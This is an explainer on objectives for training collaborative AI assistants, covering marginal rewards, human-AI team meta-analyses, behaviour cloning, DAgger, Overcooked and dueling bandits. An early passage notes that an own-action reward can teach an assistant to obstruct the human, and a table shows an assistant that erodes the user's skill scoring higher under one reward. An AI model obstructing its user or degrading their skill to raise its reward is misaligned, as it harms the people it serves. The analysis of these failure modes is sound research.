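The shared reward rightly puts helping first, but it is noisy. If the human lays 2 blocks in one game and 12 in another, the assistant's score changes by 10 for reasons unrelated to its own behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with the shared reward produced an assistant that built almost nothing. They attribute this to the noise and the assistant's uncertainty about the plan, since early in training it learned most clearly that placing blocks usually loses points.

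Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks removes the noise that the human's actions add to the reward, and it helped slightly when the researchers tried it. They warn in a footnote that it "could be dangerous", because the assistant may learn to prevent the human from acting so that it can act instead. In the table, obstruction raises the own-action reward from 4 to 7, while the pair builds two fewer blocks. An own-action reward also doesn't reward the assistant for asking a useful question, since it counts only the blocks the assistant places.

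The marginal reward, which multi-agent learning researchers call a difference reward, is the team's result minus the result without the agent's contribution. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) removes that contribution by replacing the agent's action with a default one, such as standing still, and warns that the choice of default can cause problems. Calculating the result with the default action requires the full reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment.

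If the subtracted amount, $b$, does not depend on the agent's own action, it leaves the direction of training unchanged on average. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) includes a proof for language-model agents. Its core is one line, in which $b$ multiplies the derivative of a constant:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\; b \;=\; b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a) \;=\; b\, \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0$$

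The subtraction can therefore reduce noise without changing what the AI ends up learning to do. A method called COMA subtracts the average predicted return of the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to take each one. If $q = 0.5$, guessing has a predicted return of 0.54 and asking has one of 0.85. If the sales assistant guesses and asks equally often, the average is 0.695, so asking gets a credit of 0.155 and guessing gets −0.155. Without the subtraction, both numbers would be positive, so each recorded guess would make guessing a little more likely, and only averaging over many interactions would correct this.

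The reduction in noise can be large. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), simulated firefighting agents learned with the same algorithm under different rewards. The simulator calculated each agent's marginal reward by replaying one step without that agent's suppression of the fire. The burn score (lower is better) was 26.6 per cent with the shared reward and 20.9 per cent with marginal rewards, and it was better with marginal rewards in all eight matched pairs of runs. Developers can't replay a person's behaviour in this way, so they would have to predict the result that a replay would have given.

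Long interactions add a further problem, because the AI's earlier actions affect the human's later unaided score. We can compare the person who loses skill with one whose AI keeps their unaided score at 0.8 and the pair's score at 0.85 for all 100 tasks.

| | Shared reward | Marginal to the human as she is now | Marginal to a human who never had the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | 71 | 23 | −9 |
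| Skill kept | 85 | 5 | 5 |

If we add up marginal rewards measured against the person's current skill, the harmful AI scores more than four times as high as the good one. Using the baseline from the start of the episode ranks the two correctly. So does COMA's approach, which takes the whole return that follows an action and subtracts a baseline fixed before the AI chose that action.

### Whether pairs beat their better member

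The main historical evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to measure the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

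| Comparison | Average $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the better of the two alone usually outperformed the pair. One of the studies used the same interface and an AI with 73 per cent accuracy for several tasks, and the result depended on whether the person or the AI was stronger. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and reached 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81 per cent and the pair reached 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who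 are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, always choosing the right answer when either had it would give about 88 per cent accuracy on the reviews and 95 per cent on the birds, so the pair missed far more of the possible gain on the reviews.

Results also varied by task, with performance losses when people chose among fixed options ($g = -0.27$) and apparent gains when they created something open-ended ($g = 0.19$), though only 34 effect sizes support the second figure and its confidence interval includes zero. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave input and the human made the final decision. The meta-analysis also excludes tasks that one party cannot do alone, where complementarity is most likely.

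Most of those systems predate generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up limited to generative systems, used AI agents to find papers and extract results. By late October 2026 it had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than the human alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better member alone ($g = -0.35$, or $-0.20$ without outlying experiments). The comparison with the better member uses only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Humans checked the agents' work on samples of 30 papers per stage. The estimates do not cover long-term effects such as skill retention.

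One possible reason for the losses is that people count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect of AI advice into the information it adds to what the person already knows and the distortion from how the person uses it. Suppose a doctor and an AI each conclude from the same shadow on an X-ray that the odds of pneumonia are 3 to 1. The AI's opinion adds no information, so the doctor's probability should stay at 75 per cent. A doctor who treats the two opinions as independent multiplies the odds to 9 to 1 and becomes 90 per cent sure.

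People might learn to avoid such mistakes, but few experiments gave them the chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks and gave people no feedback on whether they were right. Only 10 studies gave feedback. When the AI explained its advice, pairs without feedback did worse than their better member alone ($g = -0.31$), and pairs with feedback perhaps did better ($g = 0.3$, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48). No study assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain this result. If the effect is real, one-session averages underestimate what a pair can achieve over a longer trajectory.

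*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for designing teams that outperform both the human and the AI working alone. Three of its authors also wrote the trajectory proposal. The framework compares human and machine strengths in reasoning, memory and attention, and adds rules for coordinating them. In loan approvals, for example, an AI scores the risks while loan officers decide borderline cases and remain accountable. The team expects the largest gains in uncertain tasks such as classification and diagnosis, where people and AI make different errors. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the 2024 meta-analysis found average losses in decision tasks. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from laboratories and early prototypes, and call for long-term field studies.

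### Workflow design or alignment

Many of the recommendations from Gonzalez and colleagues concern roles, interfaces and staff training, which a company can change without retraining a model. This supports the objection, discussed by Chen and colleagues, that complementarity is a problem of workflow design and belongs to human-computer interaction, human factors and organisational research. In the sales report example, a form with a compulsory field for "calendar or financial year" would remove the ambiguity whatever objective the developer had used to train the assistant.

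Chen and colleagues reply that the model's behaviour now shapes the workflow, because it affects what users pay attention to, when they check and what they delegate. They also cite the finding that teams fail to beat their better member unless someone deliberately structures the collaboration. This finding gives their reply little support and is equally good evidence for the objection, since the people who designed the task provided most of the deliberate structure in those experiments.

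The first point is stronger. A form only covers ambiguities that its designer foresaw, and a general assistant constantly meets new ones. The Minecraft experiments varied the training method but kept the interface and the simulated human the same, and only the assistant trained on the shared reward saved the human much work. In the trajectory formula, workflow design changes the environment and the human policy, while training changes the AI policy. The return depends on all three, so a developer should compare the new model with the old one, each in its best available workflow, before crediting the training objective with a gain.

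## Behaviour cloning: imitating what people did

A developer can train an assistant without any reward by recording how people help each other and training a model to do the same. This is behaviour cloning, one of the established objectives that Chen and colleagues compare with their own. For a single output it is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \log \pi_\theta(y^{H} \mid x)$$

where $y^H$ is what a human produced for the input $x$. The demonstration step of RLHF uses this objective.

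When the data are whole interactions, someone has to have played the assistant's part, such as an experienced colleague answering the developer's questions. If $a_t^{D}$ is what this demonstrator did at step $t$, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t^{D} \mid x_t, \tau_{<t})\right]$$

The factors for the environment and the other person drop out, as they do in the gradient of the trajectory objective, so training makes the recorded interactions as probable as possible.

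Chen and colleagues object that cloning does not capture how the interaction history shapes outcomes over time. The formula above includes the history as an input but leaves out the outcomes, so a recorded interaction that ended with false figures in the report counts as much as one that ended with correct figures.

Suppose the demonstrators in the guess-or-ask example ask which year the user means in 20 per cent of cases and otherwise fill in the calendar year. If $p$ is the clone's probability of asking, training maximises $0.2 \log p + 0.8 \log(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 0.2$. With a checking rate of $q = 0.5$, the clone's expected return is

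$$0.2 \cdot 0.85 + 0.8 \cdot 0.54 = 0.602$$

Always asking would earn 0.85. More demonstrations can't bring this clone up to that level, because it already imitates perfectly. If the developer makes it always take its most likely action, it never asks and earns 0.54.

Discarding the demonstrations that ended badly helps little. If the developer keeps only interactions with a return of at least 0.85, the remaining data consist of interactions with a question (20 per cent of the original data) and those with a lucky guess (48 per cent). A clone trained on these asks 29 per cent of the time and earns an average return of 0.63. If the developer keeps only interactions with a return of 1, only lucky guesses remain, and the clone never asks.

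### How small errors compound

A clone can do badly over many steps even when the demonstrator was excellent. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the gap between the clone's performance and the demonstrator's can grow with the square of the number of steps, because the clone's actions influence which situations it meets next.

A good driver stays in the lane, so recordings of good driving contain no views from the edge of the road. If a model trained on them drifts slightly, its camera views become unfamiliar, so it steers worse and drifts further. The same problem can arise in conversations. Skilled helpers rarely make several mistakes in a row, so their records contain few examples of how to talk to someone who has just received three wrong answers.

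Suppose a clone has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step in familiar situations. In the worst case, its first mistake leads to situations where every later action is also wrong.

| Steps | Expected mistakes if each one stays isolated | Expected mistakes if the first spoils all later steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 |

Going from 10 steps to 20 doubles the number of mistakes when each mistake is isolated, but nearly quadruples it when mistakes compound. The compounding growth slows later because there can't be more mistakes than steps.

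Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound. If each step costs between 0 and 1, $C$ is the expected total cost, and $\epsilon$ is the clone's error rate in the demonstrator's situations, then

$$C(\text{clone}) \le C(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2\epsilon$$

They note that some problems really do produce this quadratic growth. Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects demonstrations in the situations the clone gets into:

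1. Train a first clone on the demonstrator's own trajectories.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the best clone's return falls short of the demonstrator's by at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the lowest average error any available policy could achieve on the situations collected. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can lower the remaining return if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. When mistakes are easy to repair, $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, but when a mistake is permanent, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than before. In the sales report example, a wrong figure lowers the return by 0.3 if the user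 notices it and by 2 if the user passes it on, which the demonstrator can't undo.

DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. It is harder to use with a human partner, because the half-trained clone has to make its mistakes with real users, and an expert then has to review the conversations and write better replies.

### When the horizon does not matter

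A more recent result shows that plain cloning can avoid the penalty altogether. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate it from work that Foster and colleagues published in 2024. The result concerns cloning with the log-probability objective above, known as log-loss. If the developer has $n$ independent trajectories and chooses among $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

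$$D_H^2(\text{clone}, \text{demonstrator}) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, applied to whole trajectories. If the return of an entire trajectory lies between 0 and 1, the clone's expected return is at most $D_H$ below the demonstrator's. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 trajectories and $\delta = 0.05$, this gap is at most 0.058, regardless of the number of turns in an interaction.

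This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 63 per cent. Foster and colleagues fix the number of trajectories and bound the mismatch over the whole trajectory, so the error allowed at each step shrinks as the horizon grows.

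The result depends on several conditions. One of the candidate policies must match the demonstrator exactly. The set of candidates must not grow with the horizon, which is roughly the case when one network uses the same parameters at every step. Training must use log-loss, because alternatives such as squared error or a simple count of mistakes do not give the same protection. The total return over the trajectory must also be bounded. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, the total can reach $T$, and the possible shortfall in return grows in proportion.

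The condition on the candidate policies is the hardest to meet. It fails when the model is too small, when it ignores part of the history, or when the demonstrator had information that the model lacks. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the error of log-loss cloning can then grow with the horizon, even when a good policy is among the candidates. For example, if the best candidate has a squared distance of 0.001 from the demonstrator, the policy that cloning picks may have a squared distance of around 0.1 after 100 steps. They also prove that no objective that sums a separate loss for each step, including those used in interactive methods such as DAgger, can avoid this growth in general. The data contain enough information to avoid it, but the known estimator that does so takes too much computation to use in practice.

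### What demonstrations leave out

Even if all these conditions hold and the clone matches the demonstrator perfectly, it may be a poor partner, because a good partner often does things that a person in its place would not do. A colleague who would need an hour to search ten years of old reports for the meaning of "last year" will sensibly not bother. A model could do it in seconds, but it won't learn to from that colleague's records. Similarly, the demonstrators who asked in only 20 per cent of cases may have found questions embarrassing, and the clone will ask just as rarely even though it doesn't have that reason.

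The demonstrator may also have known something the model can't observe. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a driving example in which the right action depends jointly on the views to the front, back and side. If the learner has no side camera, its front and back views carry no information about the right action, so every policy it could follow scores 0.5, while the demonstrator scores 1.

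Now suppose that the demonstrators in the sales example work down the corridor from the users and always know which year they mean. They fill in the right figures every time and earn 1. The model sees only the typed request, followed by the calendar year in 60 per cent of the records and the financial year in 40 per cent. It reproduces those proportions at random, so it is right with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. A wrong answer is worth −0.15 on average when $q = 0.5$, so the clone earns

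$$0.52 \cdot 1 + 0.48 \cdot (-0.15) = 0.448$$

A model trained to imitate perfect demonstrators has performed worse than one trained to imitate mediocre demonstrators. The perfect demonstrators never needed to ask questions, so their data contained none for the model to imitate.

Sometimes a developer can tell in advance whether hidden information will cause trouble. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a test for whether imitation is feasible using only the demonstrations and a diagram of which variables influence which. They add that imitation can still be possible when the test fails, if the demonstrator's trajectories contain the right numerical information. A long interaction may also reveal the missing fact. Once the user has corrected one figure, a clone that takes the history into account could use the right year for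 the rest of the report.

The problem gets worse when the hidden facts are distributed differently after deployment. If the demonstrations came from an accounts department where 90 per cent of users meant the financial year, the clone would fill in the financial year 90 per cent of the time and earn 0.333 among the original users. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that in such cases the demonstrations don't determine the right policy if the reward depends on the hidden facts. A learner that also receives rewards can still use the same demonstrations and reach the best policy.

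### The clone as a partner: Overcooked

Cloning also has advantages. It needs no reward, so training cannot exploit a mistaken one, and the clone's behaviour stays near what people have actually done. It is a simple way to estimate the human policy $\pi_H$ in the trajectory formula, where the aim is to match what people do. Later researchers have fine-tuned language models on real user messages for the same purpose.

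In the classic study, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and deliver the soup on a dish for a shared reward of 20. Some of the five kitchen layouts made collisions likely, and one divided the kitchen so that neither cook could serve a soup alone.

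For each layout, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing together and kept between 12 and 17 games. They split these into halves and trained a human clone on each. One clone served as a training partner, and the other stood in for the human during testing.

Agents trained only with copies of themselves, or with a small population of similar agents, did very well with those partners. When paired with the stand-in human, they struggled to match a behaviour clone used directly as the assistant. In one layout, two human players used both pots, but the self-trained agent used only the top one and waited there for soup while its partner filled the bottom one. The agent that did best was trained by reinforcement learning with a behaviour clone as its partner, and it learned to use either pot, depending on its partner.

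Behaviour cloning was thus mediocre for training the assistant's policy but useful for modelling the human's. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiments also used an assistant trained by imitation as a baseline for one trained on the shared reward.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five layouts with one of three agents, for 400 time steps per game. The agent trained with a clone scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all layouts, its advantage was statistically significant over both the self-trained agent ($p = 0.01$) and the population-trained one ($p < 0.01$).

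The evidence is weaker than it looks from those figures. The researchers had removed 41 games, many of them because people were testing the AI's limits and not trying to cook. With these games restored, the advantage over the self-trained agent fell just short of significance ($p = 0.06$). The user study also did not include a clone as the assistant. The researchers plausibly infer that a clone would have done worse, since the trained agent sometimes beat pairs of humans and a clone rarely does better than the people it imitates.

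The clones also had the faults described above. They sometimes got stuck repeating the same action, such as walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. In two layouts, the clones were poor models of people, and the agents trained with them did worse. Unlike people, the clones could not adapt to a partner during a game. When the clone was competent, an agent trained with it from the start tended to let it do all the cooking, so in most layouts the researchers had to begin with self-play before introducing the clone.

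Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that their agent had benefited simply from meeting more varied situations, but a later result gives that idea some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in one of the same layouts. Only CoMeDi, an agent trained to handle diverse conventions, beat the average score of 3.25 that people reached with an expert human partner ($p = 0.045$).

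However, a varied pool of skilled partners does not cover everything people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a human who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained with partners that all favoured onion soup kept adding onions to the pot, and the mixed soup was worthless. A clone of that person would at least have copied the habit of picking up tomatoes. In 2024, *BCR-DRL* still used the clones from the original study as stand-ins for people.

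### Combining demonstrations with preferences

RLHF fits its reward model to preferences alone. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, fit it to demonstrations and preferences at once. In simplified form, they solve

$$\max_{\theta}\; w \cdot \log P(\text{demonstrations} \mid \pi_\theta) + \log P(\text{comparisons} \mid r_\theta)$$

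where $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy under the reward $r_\theta$, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The weight $w$ sets how much the demonstrations count, and $w = 0$ gives ordinary RLHF. The comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. Because the policy is tied to the reward, a demonstration is also evidence about what people value.

This works well if the demonstrators acted on the same values that the comparisons express. Suppose people prefer the interaction in which the model asks a question in 70 per cent of comparisons, while demonstrators ask 20 per cent of the time. With equal amounts of data, equal weights, $\beta = 1$ and a model that starts out equally likely to guess or ask, the joint solution is to ask 45 per cent of the time. The comparisons alone would have given 70 per cent, but the demonstrators' bad habit of guessing lowered the estimated value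 of asking.

Li and colleagues report large improvements over existing methods on language models and simulated robots, especially when one kind of data was scarce or poor. Pooling should help most in those cases, since a few hundred comparisons may leave most of the reward undetermined. Neither set of tasks had a person acting alongside the AI.

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) presents BRIDGE, a method that uses demonstrations to narrow the search for a policy. BRIDGE first trains a clone, then considers only policies whose trajectories are close to the clone's in Hellinger distance. It runs pairs of policies from this set, asks an expert which of the two trajectories is better, and updates its estimate of the expert's preferences. The set's radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$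 is the number of demonstrations.

The benefit appears in BRIDGE's bound on regret, the total return lost during learning compared with the best policy. For a fixed number of comparisons, regret approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate. In simulated control tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than either cloning or preference learning alone.

The proof assumes that the demonstrator already follows the best policy. This is reasonable for an expert operating a robot arm, but false for the demonstrators who ask in 20 per cent of cases. As their demonstrations accumulate, the set of policies narrows towards asking 20 per cent of the time. It eventually excludes always asking, and no later comparison can restore that policy.

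## Dueling bandits: choosing the output that wins comparisons

A developer who has neither good demonstrations nor a numerical reward can still show people two outputs and ask which is better. A dueling bandit is a one-step learning problem in which such comparisons are the only feedback. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses one of $K$ machines with unknown payoffs and sees only what that machine pays. In the dueling version, the learner picks two options at a time and finds out only which one won.

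*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, conference paper 2009, journal article 2012) gives the standard definition. Its main example is a search engine with several ranking methods, one of which suits a new user best. The engine mixes the results of two methods in one list, and the user's clicks show which method she prefers. Her satisfaction has no natural scale, so clicks are more reliable than ratings out of ten.

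Option $i$ beats option $j$ with a fixed probability, $P(i \succ j) = \tfrac12 + \varepsilon(i, j)$. The table gives invented probabilities for the sales report when raters see only the assistant's first reply. Each entry is the probability that the row's option beats the column's.

| | Guess calendar year | Ask | Guess financial year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess calendar year | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Ask | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
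| Guess financial year | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The learner tries to keep its regret low. If $b^*$ is the best option and the learner shows $b_1^{(t)}$ and $b_2^{(t)}$ in round $t$, the regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\varepsilon\big(b^*, b_1^{(t)}\big) + \varepsilon\big(b^*, b_2^{(t)}\big)\Big]$$

Here $b^*$ is the calendar-year guess. Showing the question and the financial-year guess gives a regret of $0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5$, and showing the calendar-year guess with the question gives 0.2. Comparing the calendar-year guess with itself gives no regret but provides no information, so a learner has to accept some regret to find the best option. Yue and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected regret grows in proportion to $\log T$, which only doubles when the number of rounds goes from a thousand to a million. They prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant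 factor.

In a contextual dueling bandit, the learner sees a context before it chooses the two options, and the win probabilities depend on that context. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, measure regret against the best policy in a given set:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac12 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[D_t\big(\pi(x_t), a_t\big) + D_t\big(\pi(x_t), b_t\big)\Big]$$

$D_t$ is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two options shown. If the options shown are the question and the financial-year guess, the best policy again guesses the calendar year, and the regret is $\tfrac12(0.4 + 0.6) = 0.5$, as before. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this framework to language models. The context is the prompt, the options are responses, and a human annotator picks the winner.

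### Double Thompson sampling on three options

Thompson sampling is an old method for deciding when to try uncertain options. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each unknown quantity, draws a random value from each distribution, and acts as if those values were true. In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016), the learner makes two separate sets of draws in each round, one for each option it shows.

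Suppose the learner has compared each pair from the table 40 times, and the results match the probabilities exactly. The calendar-year guess has beaten the question 28 to 12 and the financial-year guess 32 to 8, and the question has beaten the financial-year guess 24 to 16. Round 121 then goes as follows:

1. **Rule out unlikely winners.** The algorithm adds a margin of $\sqrt{\alpha \log t / n}$ to each observed win rate, where $n$ is the number of comparisons for that pair and $\alpha$ sets how cautious to be. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the margin is 0.27. The question might still beat the calendar-year guess, because $0.30 + 0.27$ is above one half. The financial-year guess reaches only 0.47 against the calendar-year guess, so it can beat at most one of its two rivals, while each of the other options might beat both. It drops out of the running for first place in the pair.
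2. **Choose the first option.** For each pair, the algorithm draws a plausible win rate from a Beta distribution with parameters (wins + 1) and (losses + 1). Suppose the draws are 0.66 for the calendar-year guess over the question, 0.81 for it over the financial-year guess, and 0.55 for the question over the financial-year guess. The calendar-year guess wins both its contests, so it comes first.
3. **Choose the second option.** The algorithm draws new win rates against the first option, say 0.36 for the question and 0.18 for the financial-year guess. The calendar-year guess counts as 0.5 against itself, which is the highest of the three, so the algorithm pairs it with itself.
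4. **Compare and record.** The learner shows the pair and updates its win counts if the two options differ.

If the new draw for the question had been above 0.5, the algorithm would normally have compared the question with the calendar-year guess again. A draw that high occurs about 0.6 per cent of the time at 28 wins to 12, compared with 11 per cent at 7 to 3. The learner therefore explores less as evidence accumulates.

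Without the first step, the algorithm could keep choosing the wrong option. Wu and Liu give an example in which the best option beats every rival only 50.1 per cent of the time, while a second option loses narrowly to the best but beats all the others every time. In random draws, the best option appears to lose about half its contests, so the algorithm would keep choosing the second option. The first step rules out the second option once enough comparisons have shown that it loses to the best.

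### Condorcet and von Neumann winners

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option more than half the time. The calendar-year guess is one in the table above, but there may be no such option even when every person has consistent preferences. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, illustrates this with three groups of voters choosing a pizza:

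| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Hawaiian |
| 2 | Mushroom | Hawaiian | Pepperoni |
| 3 | Hawaiian | Pepperoni | Mushroom |

If the groups are the same size, pepperoni beats mushroom by two votes to one, mushroom beats Hawaiian by two to one, and Hawaiian beats pepperoni by two to one. Whichever pizza the learner settles on, there is another that two thirds of people would prefer.

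Dudík and colleagues propose looking for a mixture of options instead. A von Neumann winner chooses option $a$ with probability $w(a)$, such that

$$\sum_a w(a)\, P(a \succ b) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every option } b$$

so no rival beats the mixture more than half the time. In the pizza example, the mixture gives each pizza a probability of one third. Against a rival that always serves pepperoni, it wins with probability $\tfrac13\big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac23\big) = \tfrac12$, and the same holds for the other two.

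Such a mixture always exists. In a game where two players each choose a pizza and the more popular choice wins, both players have the same options and rules, so neither has an advantage. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that each player has a mixture that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the other chooses. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture puts all its probability on that option.

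Condorcet winners can be missing in practical problems too. Dudík and colleagues sampled sets of search-ranking methods from a collection of 136 and simulated users' clicks. Larger sets had a Condorcet winner less often. Even so, in more than a million samples, no mixture needed more than five options, and the vast majority needed one or three.

Another candidate is the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others, which Wu and Liu's algorithm looks for. It always exists, but duplicates can change it. If the menu lists pepperoni twice, Hawaiian beats both entries and becomes the only Copeland winner, although nobody's taste has changed. The von Neumann mixture just divides pepperoni's third between the two entries. This resistance to duplicates is useful for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways.

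Context can also remove a cycle. If the learner can tell which group a customer belongs to, serving each group its favourite beats every other policy.

### A formula that gives every policy one half

In their table of objectives, Chen and colleagues represent dueling bandits by

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(y, y') \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathbf{1}(y \succ y')\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(y \succ y')$ is 1 if $y$ wins and 0 otherwise. Read literally, both outputs come from the policy in training. If the two draws are independent and every comparison has a winner, the formula gives the same value for every policy. To see why, write $J$ for the expected win:

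$$J = \sum_{y,\, y'} \pi(y)\,\pi(y')\,P(y \succ y') = \sum_{y,\, y'} \pi(y)\,\pi(y')\,P(y' \succ y)$$

The second sum only swaps the names of the two outputs. One of them has to win, so $P(y \succ y') + P(y' \succ y) = 1$. Adding the two sums gives $2J = 1$, so $J = 1/2$.

Suppose a policy asks 20 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses the calendar year, and a coin toss decides between identical replies. When the policy is compared with itself, pairs of identical replies contribute $0.02 + 0.32$ to its win rate, and mixed pairs contribute $0.16 \cdot 0.7 + 0.16 \cdot 0.3 = 0.16$. The win rate is 0.5, as it would be for a policy that always asks or never does, so training cannot improve it.

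If identical replies count as ties and score 0, the formula does distinguish between policies, but the scores don't depend on what people prefer. A policy that asks with probability $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, which is highest when it asks half the time. Dropping independence doesn't help either, because the policy could then raise its score by making $y'$ deliberately bad.

The formula makes sense if the second output comes from a rival policy $\mu$:

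$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\mathbf{1}(y \succ y')\big]$$

Liu et al. and Dudík et al. both define contests between policies this way. In the sales example, a policy that always guesses the calendar year now scores 0.6 against a rival that asks half the time, and a policy that always asks scores 0.4. The rival can be a copy of the current model, as long as the developer keeps the copy fixed while updating the original. Developers can also collect comparisons by drawing both responses from the current model, then train it to make the winners more likely. The problem arises only when both sides of the contest change together in the objective.

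When preferences form a cycle, the policy that does best against a fixed rival can lose to another policy. For example, Hawaiian is the best reply to a rival that always serves pepperoni, but it loses to mushroom. The developer can avoid depending on one rival by choosing the von Neumann winner, the policy with the best worst-case result, $\max_\pi \min_\mu P(\pi \succ \mu)$.

If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, cycles cannot occur, because each response has a score and the one with the highest score beats the rest. Liu and colleagues show that the von Neumann winner is then the policy with the highest expected reward. If the policy can choose freely for each prompt, dueling bandits therefore have the same optimal policy as the single-output objective. They differ in how the learner collects comparisons.

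### Answers that change the next prompt

The learner in a contextual dueling bandit does not influence which context comes next. In most of their analysis, Dudík and colleagues assume that each context is drawn independently at random. According to *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026), bandit models are simpler and need less computation than full reinforcement learning because they use immediate feedback and ignore how actions change later states.

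In a conversation, the next prompt depends on the assistant's reply. A bandit algorithm treats the two as unrelated, so a clarifying question gets no credit for the information it produces.

Suppose raters who see one turn prefer the direct answer 70 per cent of the time, as in the table. Guessing then has the lowest regret, even though it returns 0.54 and asking returns 0.85 at a checking rate of $q = 0.5$. Collecting more comparisons would only increase the learner's confidence in guessing.

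Chen and colleagues point out that people may like an action in the moment even though it leads to a worse trajectory, for example by increasing overreliance.

### Narrow wins and large losses

Raters could instead compare finished interactions, so that they know whether the figures were right. This removes the problem with the next prompt, but a comparison still records only which interaction won, not by how much. The table compares guessing the calendar year with asking, for $q = 0.5$.

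| What happens after a guess | Probability | Return from guessing | Return from asking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guess is right | 0.6 | 1 | 0.85 | Guessing, by 0.15 |
| It is wrong and the user notices | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.85 | Asking, by 0.15 |
| It is wrong and the user does not notice | 0.2 | −1 | 0.85 | Asking, by 1.85 |

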